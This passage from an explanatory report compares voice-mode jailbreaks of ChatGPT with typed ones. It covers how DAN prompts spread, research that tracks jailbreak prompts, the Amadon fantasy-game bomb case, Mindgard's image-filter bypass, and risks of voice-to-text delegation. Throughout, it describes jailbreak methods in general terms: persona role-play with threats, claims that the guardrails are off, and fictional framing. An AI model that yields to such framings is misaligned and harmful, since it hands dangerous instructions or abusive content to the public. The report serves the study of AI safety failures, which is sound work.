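None of these figures measures successful jailbreaks. The tutorial's 320,000 views include repeat views, as well as views from people who were only curious or who tried the method and failed. Bookmarks are a slightly better sign than views that someone meant to use a prompt, and the Ani post got one for every 250 views. Zhang reported that posts with the hashtag "Dan mode" had more than 40 million views on Xiaohongshu by June 10, 2024. If the average viewer watched 40 of these videos, about a million people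 saw them, and most of those people may never have opened ChatGPT.

### Why recordings travel further than transcripts

A recording of AVM singing "Eleanor Rigby" is funny within seconds. A transcript would show some song titles and lyrics without letting the reader hear the singing. Sound also helps when the audience doesn't share the language. Li's followers struggled with DAN's English, but one still praised its timbre, especially when it swore.

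Voice clips can spread even when the output breaks no rule. The Daily Dot's *TikTok’s favorite new trend?* describes an account that began posting clips in May 2025 of ChatGPT's voice stuttering and babbling in response to absurd requests, with added visuals. The babble would mean nothing in a transcript. However, no study appears to have compared how widely the same jailbreak spreads as a recording and as a transcript, so the advantage of sound is an inference from cases like these.

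Platforms played different roles in spreading jailbreaks. Jailbreakers interviewed for a study summarized in PsyPost's *LLM red teamers* described a loose community on Twitter, Reddit and Discord whose members shared prompts and built on one another's discoveries. Text is easy to copy and correct on those sites. DAN found an audience on TikTok, where comments gave users a reason to make tutorials. On X, people posted within hours of a launch, and reporters could quickly find their posts. Reddit users also shared audio clips, including one of a demonic voice that TechRadar covered, but that voice came from a bug rather than a jailbreak.

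YouTube played little visible part in spreading DAN, the songs or the Ani tips. Its longer videos could show a whole call, including the refusals, but creators can edit them as freely as shorter ones. The best-known YouTube case, the robot that fired a BB gun, came from a polished production rather than an exchange of techniques among users.

### Tracking typed prompts

Researchers have followed typed jailbreaks much more systematically than spoken ones. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Users had labeled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. Three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts to check those labels and agreed almost perfectly. Xinyue Shen later led the VoiceJailbreak study.

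To identify versions of the same jailbreak, the team then compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked two prompts if their similarity, based on this distance, was above 0.5, and an algorithm then found 131 groups of closely connected prompts.

About 91 percent of the groups of jailbreak prompts had fewer than nine prompts, shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once.

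The group of prompts containing the original DAN prompt first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and had stopped spreading by the end of October, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching against it. Five months later, DAN was popular on TikTok. Either the name and personality had outlasted the text that Shen and colleagues were tracking, or users had changed the wording enough to get past the patches. Shen and colleagues found that, on a November 2023 version of ChatGPT, altering 10 percent of the words in the most effective prompts raised their attack success rate from 0.477 to 0.857.

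Their data also suggest that some of the spread happens out of public view. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because users asked one another not to post them where developers might notice. The Chinese users who blamed Li for talking to reporters had the same worry.

A search of research papers found no equivalent study for voice. Shen and colleagues' method matches wording, so it wouldn't transfer easily. Two people could play Smith's game with different songs and have almost no sentences in common, and transcripts of two calls about "Eleanor Rigby" could look alike even if only one involved a jailbreak. A researcher would need to collect the recordings, find out what users had typed beforehand, and label the sequence of moves and the tone of voice, but TikTok clips rarely come with that information.

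Researchers have built large collections of audio jailbreaks from text. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) gathered 1,495 typed jailbreaks, some from Reddit, and used Google's text-to-speech models to read them in 118 voices with four English accents. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) also used synthetic speech and left natural recordings for future work. These collections can help test a model, but they aren't evidence of what people have actually said to one.

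The closest thing to tracking how these prompts spread is research on romance with AI. *My Dataset of Love* (2025) studied several Xiaohongshu hashtags, including #DAN, and found that #DAN drew high engagement. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), one of the researchers read discussions on the platform daily from September 2024 to March 2025, including those tagged #DAN. The researchers wanted to understand how people love an AI partner, so they didn't record which prompt each user had copied, from whom, or whether it worked.

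## How voice cases compare with text jailbreaks

The DAN that TikTok users flirted with in March 2024 began as text, and people kept typing jailbreaks into ChatGPT after AVM appeared. Three text jailbreaks from 2022 to 2026 are useful to compare with the voice cases.

### DAN and the prompt-sharing sites

In December 2022, a 22-year-old college student named Walker posted a prompt on Reddit that told ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, reported that Walker put it together in about an hour and a half of testing. Within days some users found that it had stopped working, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Others changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which appeared on February 4, 2023, gave the character 35 tokens, took some away for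 each refusal, and threatened it with death at zero. Vice reported that DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM followed three days later.

Much of the output was offensive or silly. DAN blamed the CIA for killing John F. Kennedy and swore while adding 1 and 1. But it refused when Vice's reporter asked for the worst word it knew.

Some typed prompts went further. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reported that one could get GPT-4 to explain in detail how to make a Molotov cocktail. A user had sent it to Alex Albert, a computer science student who opened a website called Jailbreak Chat in early 2023, where visitors could submit prompts and vote on how well they worked. Sites like this soon overtook the forums as a source of jailbreak prompts, and from September 2023 on they supplied at least three-quarters of the new ones that Shen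 and colleagues collected.

### Amadon's fantasy game

In September 2024, the month AVM sang "Eleanor Rigby", a hacker and artist who goes by Amadon got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT. It refused his first, direct request but complied after he told it that they were playing a game in a fantasy world where its content rules no longer applied, according to GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack*. OpenAI did not comment.

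The news site TechCrunch interviewed Amadon and showed the instructions to an explosives expert. According to Security Affairs' *Hacker tricked ChatGPT into providing detailed instructions to make a homemade bomb*, the expert confirmed that someone could build a bomb from them.

### Mindgard's image prompt

In early May 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British startup that sells red teaming, examined a typed prompt that people were sharing because it made ChatGPT draw odd, funny pictures. They changed a word or two and got images of gore and sexual violence instead.

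The prompt never named those subjects. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called it "perfectly innocent-looking" in a June 2026 BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. But according to the company's own account, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, the researchers had told ChatGPT that its guardrails were off and that it could generate without restriction, which is close to what Walker told it in 2022.

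Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the prompt worked again after the researchers made more small changes to it. Mindgard suspected that OpenAI had put a simple classifier in front of the model without changing how the model behaved.

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes an earlier flaw that followed a similar course. It allowed users to make sexualized images of real people. Mindgard found it on January 1 and reported it on January 28. OpenAI told the BBC it had fixed a problem with nude deepfakes, apparently the same one, and the researchers responded by showing the BBC a new image they had made with a different method.

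### The cases side by side

| | Typed DAN prompts | Amadon | Mindgard | Voice cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per attempt | 90 minutes to write the first; seconds to paste it | Several turns; total time unknown | One prompt with a word or two changed | Several rounds of a game for "Eleanor Rigby"; two short turns for the VoiceJailbreak stories |
| Exact repeatability | High for the wording | Low, because accounts give only the general method | High for anyone with the wording, which the BBC withheld | Low for a live call; high for a stored recording |
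| Ease of automation | High | Moderate, because the method takes several turns | High | Low in an app; high through a developer interface |
| Usefulness for planning harm | Mostly low; some weapons instructions | High, in an expert's judgment | Low for an attack; real for sexual deepfakes | Low for songs and swearing; higher in some tests |
| Proof that output is real | Other users could run the prompt | Expert review of the text | BBC reporters saw the prompt and images | Smith's interview; Epic's admission about Vader; little for most clips |
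| Speed of repair | Days, by users' accounts | Unknown | Weeks, and only after a press inquiry | 30 minutes for Vader's swearing; unknown for AVM's singing |
| Return after repair | Yes, through new versions | Unknown | Yes, after small changes | Yes for Vader; undocumented for AVM's songs |

After Walker spent 90 minutes on his text jailbreak, anyone could paste it, whereas someone who speaks a jailbreak has to spend time on every attempt. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), three kinds of attack averaged 49 to 64 words as text and 23 to 26 seconds as audio. At that length, twenty attempts would take about eight minutes of talking, not counting the replies.

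Voice jailbreaks were also slower to test than text jailbreaks at first. For *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, researchers ran about 100 conversations a day by hand. Shen and colleagues' earlier study of typed prompts used 107,250 samples: 30 questions in each of 13 forbidden categories, each combined with 55 jailbreak prompts and asked five times. Running that many voice conversations at 100 a day would have taken almost three years. Voice testing was slow because it had to go through the phone app, a limit that ended once OpenAI sold developers access to its voice models.

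An exact prompt is good evidence because a skeptic can try it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the claim false. Mindgard reported in July 2026 that its image prompt also worked on Grok. When the reporter for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* tried it, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard answered that enough attempts would eventually succeed, which may be true but is very hard to disprove.

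A skeptic checking a voice clip usually has only the sound, which may not come from the product. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) describes an attacker who releases hate speech in a company's signature voice, such as OpenAI's Cove, to make listeners lose faith in the company's safeguards. The attacker could do this with text-to-speech software, without talking to ChatGPT. Screenshots are even easier to fake, but readers have learned to distrust them.

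How quickly a company fixes a jailbreak seems to depend on the company and the publicity, and hardly at all on whether the user spoke or typed. Epic had one character to fix, in a game that many children play, and clips were already circulating, whereas OpenAI had a security firm's report that no one outside the two companies had seen.

Text jailbreaks also show that calling a jailbreak "fixed" can be misleading. Shen and colleagues tested widely shared prompts on dated versions of the model behind ChatGPT. The average attack success rate was 0.685 on the March 2023 version, 0.671 on the June version and 0.103 on the November version. This decline was slower than reports that DAN stopped working within days would suggest, probably because users were noticing that one particular wording had failed, while the researchers' sample included versions that people had already revised. Even in November,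 automatic rewording took fewer than ten tries on average to beat the lower success rate.

Something similar may have happened with speech, since later audio versions of GPT-4o resisted the old VoiceJailbreak stories but not some other text jailbreaks when these were read aloud.

### What speech itself changes

Voice jailbreaks can make ChatGPT sing, moan or mock an accent, which text jailbreaks can't do. These outputs exist only as sound, so transcript checks can miss them. *Beyond Content* (2026) created such examples deliberately, using GPT-4o to write sentences that suggested horror, sarcasm or sexual tension without any explicit words, and an expressive synthetic voice to speak them. The examples were intended for training detectors, since a filter that looks for bad words would pass every line.

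The other clear difference is that speech can't be withdrawn once the user has heard it, and a live conversation usually leaves little time to check it first. A developer can hold an image until a classifier has checked all of it. OpenAI says it has several layers of protection meant to keep forbidden images from reaching users, but Mindgard's images still reached its researchers. The extra time helps only if the checks catch what they are meant to block.

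It is much less clear that speech makes a model easier to persuade. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* found that delivery mattered more than emotional wording, but in tests by Yu and colleagues, tone alone did little to get models to answer plainly harmful requests. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared the toxicity of replies to spoken and typed prompts in two downloadable models. The differences were small. Microsoft's Phi-4 was somewhat more toxic in reply to spoken prompts, and Qwen2 in reply to typed ones.

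Voice jailbreaks differ from text jailbreaks mainly in what the model produces and who hears it. A child too young to type can talk to an AI teddy bear, and a passenger in a Tesla hears answers to questions someone else asked.

### Age, weaker models and press interest

Several other contrasts would probably disappear if the products were the same age. People test a new product's limits whether they type or talk. Walker posted DAN within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Smith posted his duet within days of AVM's, and players got Darth Vader to swear the morning the character launched. By September 2024, people had been testing the limits of typed ChatGPT for almost two years, so the easy jokes were old and a typed jailbreak had to produce something like bomb instructions to make the news.

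Voice users also had a weaker model for much of the period. By July 2026, typed ChatGPT had GPT-5.5, while Willison noted that AVM was still on a GPT-4o-era model. A weaker model gives an attacker worse help, but its safety training may also be older, and AVM scored well below its successor on illicit requests.

OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-Live supports the point about usefulness. The company's safety group concluded that the voice models, working alone, could not plausibly reach the "High" level in any of the three categories it tracks: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI didn't run the self-improvement tests, because GPT-Live-1 was less capable than GPT-5.5 on several measures of intelligence.

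Press interest is harder to separate from speech. A news site can embed a song, but it needs an expert to confirm that a bomb recipe is real. Few reporters will consult an expert about a voice that swears.

### Are voice jailbreaks embarrassing and typed ones dangerous?

The "Eleanor Rigby" duet looks trivial next to Amadon's instructions. Both are among the most famous cases, but for different reasons.

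Many people wrote text jailbreaks for fun. SessionGloomy, the Reddit user behind DAN 5.0, told Getahun that it was "just a fun task" to see whether it would get past the filters and how popular the post would be compared with other people's DANs. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, and it picked the wrong team.

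*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models in late 2022 and early 2023. It describes the activity as non-malicious and lists motives including curiosity, entertainment and popularity. However, the researchers recruited people who had posted their attacks publicly, plus others whom those people recommended, so they would have missed anyone quietly using a jailbreak to commit fraud. Viral clips of voice jailbreaks have the same bias toward people who wanted an audience.

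Voice systems have failed in more serious ways than the singing in popular TikTok clips, though these failures are unlikely to spread as videos. Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, at least some of it in a celebrity's voice. ChatGPT's older voice feature answered nearly every question about fraud when it was set within a story.

On weapons, though, text jailbreaks do look worse than voice cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) describes users who got past refusals and obtained instructions accurate enough to be dangerous. According to the summary, OpenAI then suspended accounts but did not notify the authorities. The summary is AI-generated, so it is a poor basis for judging how accurate the instructions were.

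Reason's *The Night I Asked ChatGPT How To Build a Bomb* (2024) argued that tricking ChatGPT into giving a real bomb recipe is nothing to worry about. The best argument for that view is that a determined person could find the same material elsewhere. TechCrunch's expert found that Amadon's instructions could work, but the published finding doesn't address whether ChatGPT made them easier to get. The argument is weaker for a system that can also correct a builder's mistakes.

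Dangerous cases are also more likely to appear in text because someone planning an attack would choose to type. Typing gives access to the stronger models and to prompts that other people have already tested, and it produces written steps to follow. Such a person would have little reason to use a voice mode even if it were exactly as easy to jailbreak, so the shortage of alarming voice clips is weak evidence that voice modes are more secure.

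The claim is therefore roughly right for instructions, but not when the harm happens to the listener. A voice can frighten a lonely man out of his house at three in the morning, as Ani did, or expose a child who can't yet read to sexual talk. Neither case required a clever jailbreak, and both are too serious to be called embarrassing.

### When a voice model hands over the hard part

The distinction between voice and text is less clear in GPT-Live because the voice model delegates harder requests to a text model, initially GPT-5.5. Refusals learned by the text model can therefore also apply to spoken requests. OpenAI ran its published tests with delegation on, so part of GPT-Live's better score on illicit requests may be due to GPT-5.5.

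The text model's safeguards cover only the requests that the voice model hands over. If the voice model answers a dangerous question from its own knowledge, those safeguards don't apply. Singing, moaning and insulting accents also stay with the voice model, because they are part of the vocal performance. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* explains that speech streams to the user while delegated work runs on a separate path. The voice model could therefore say something it shouldn't while GPT-5.5 is still preparing a refusal.

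Delegation might also carry a jailbreak from the voice model to the text model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that the two models share the conversation's context. A fantasy game that a user sets up aloud could therefore reach the text model along with the question, and text models have also failed in such games. If the game works on both models, the caller would get help from the stronger text model that AVM could never have given, which would bring voice jailbreaks closer to text jailbreaks in the harm they can do. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

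Products built by other companies may not inherit OpenAI's text safeguards at all. In *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, OpenAI offers developers a choice between an OpenAI model, such as GPT-6 Astra, and a third party's. Its developer documentation confirms that they can choose the model separately from the voice and can connect any model they like (OpenAI calls this "client delegation"). Two apps could use the same GPT-Live voice and give very different answers to Amadon's question, and a caller could not tell from the voice which model had answered.
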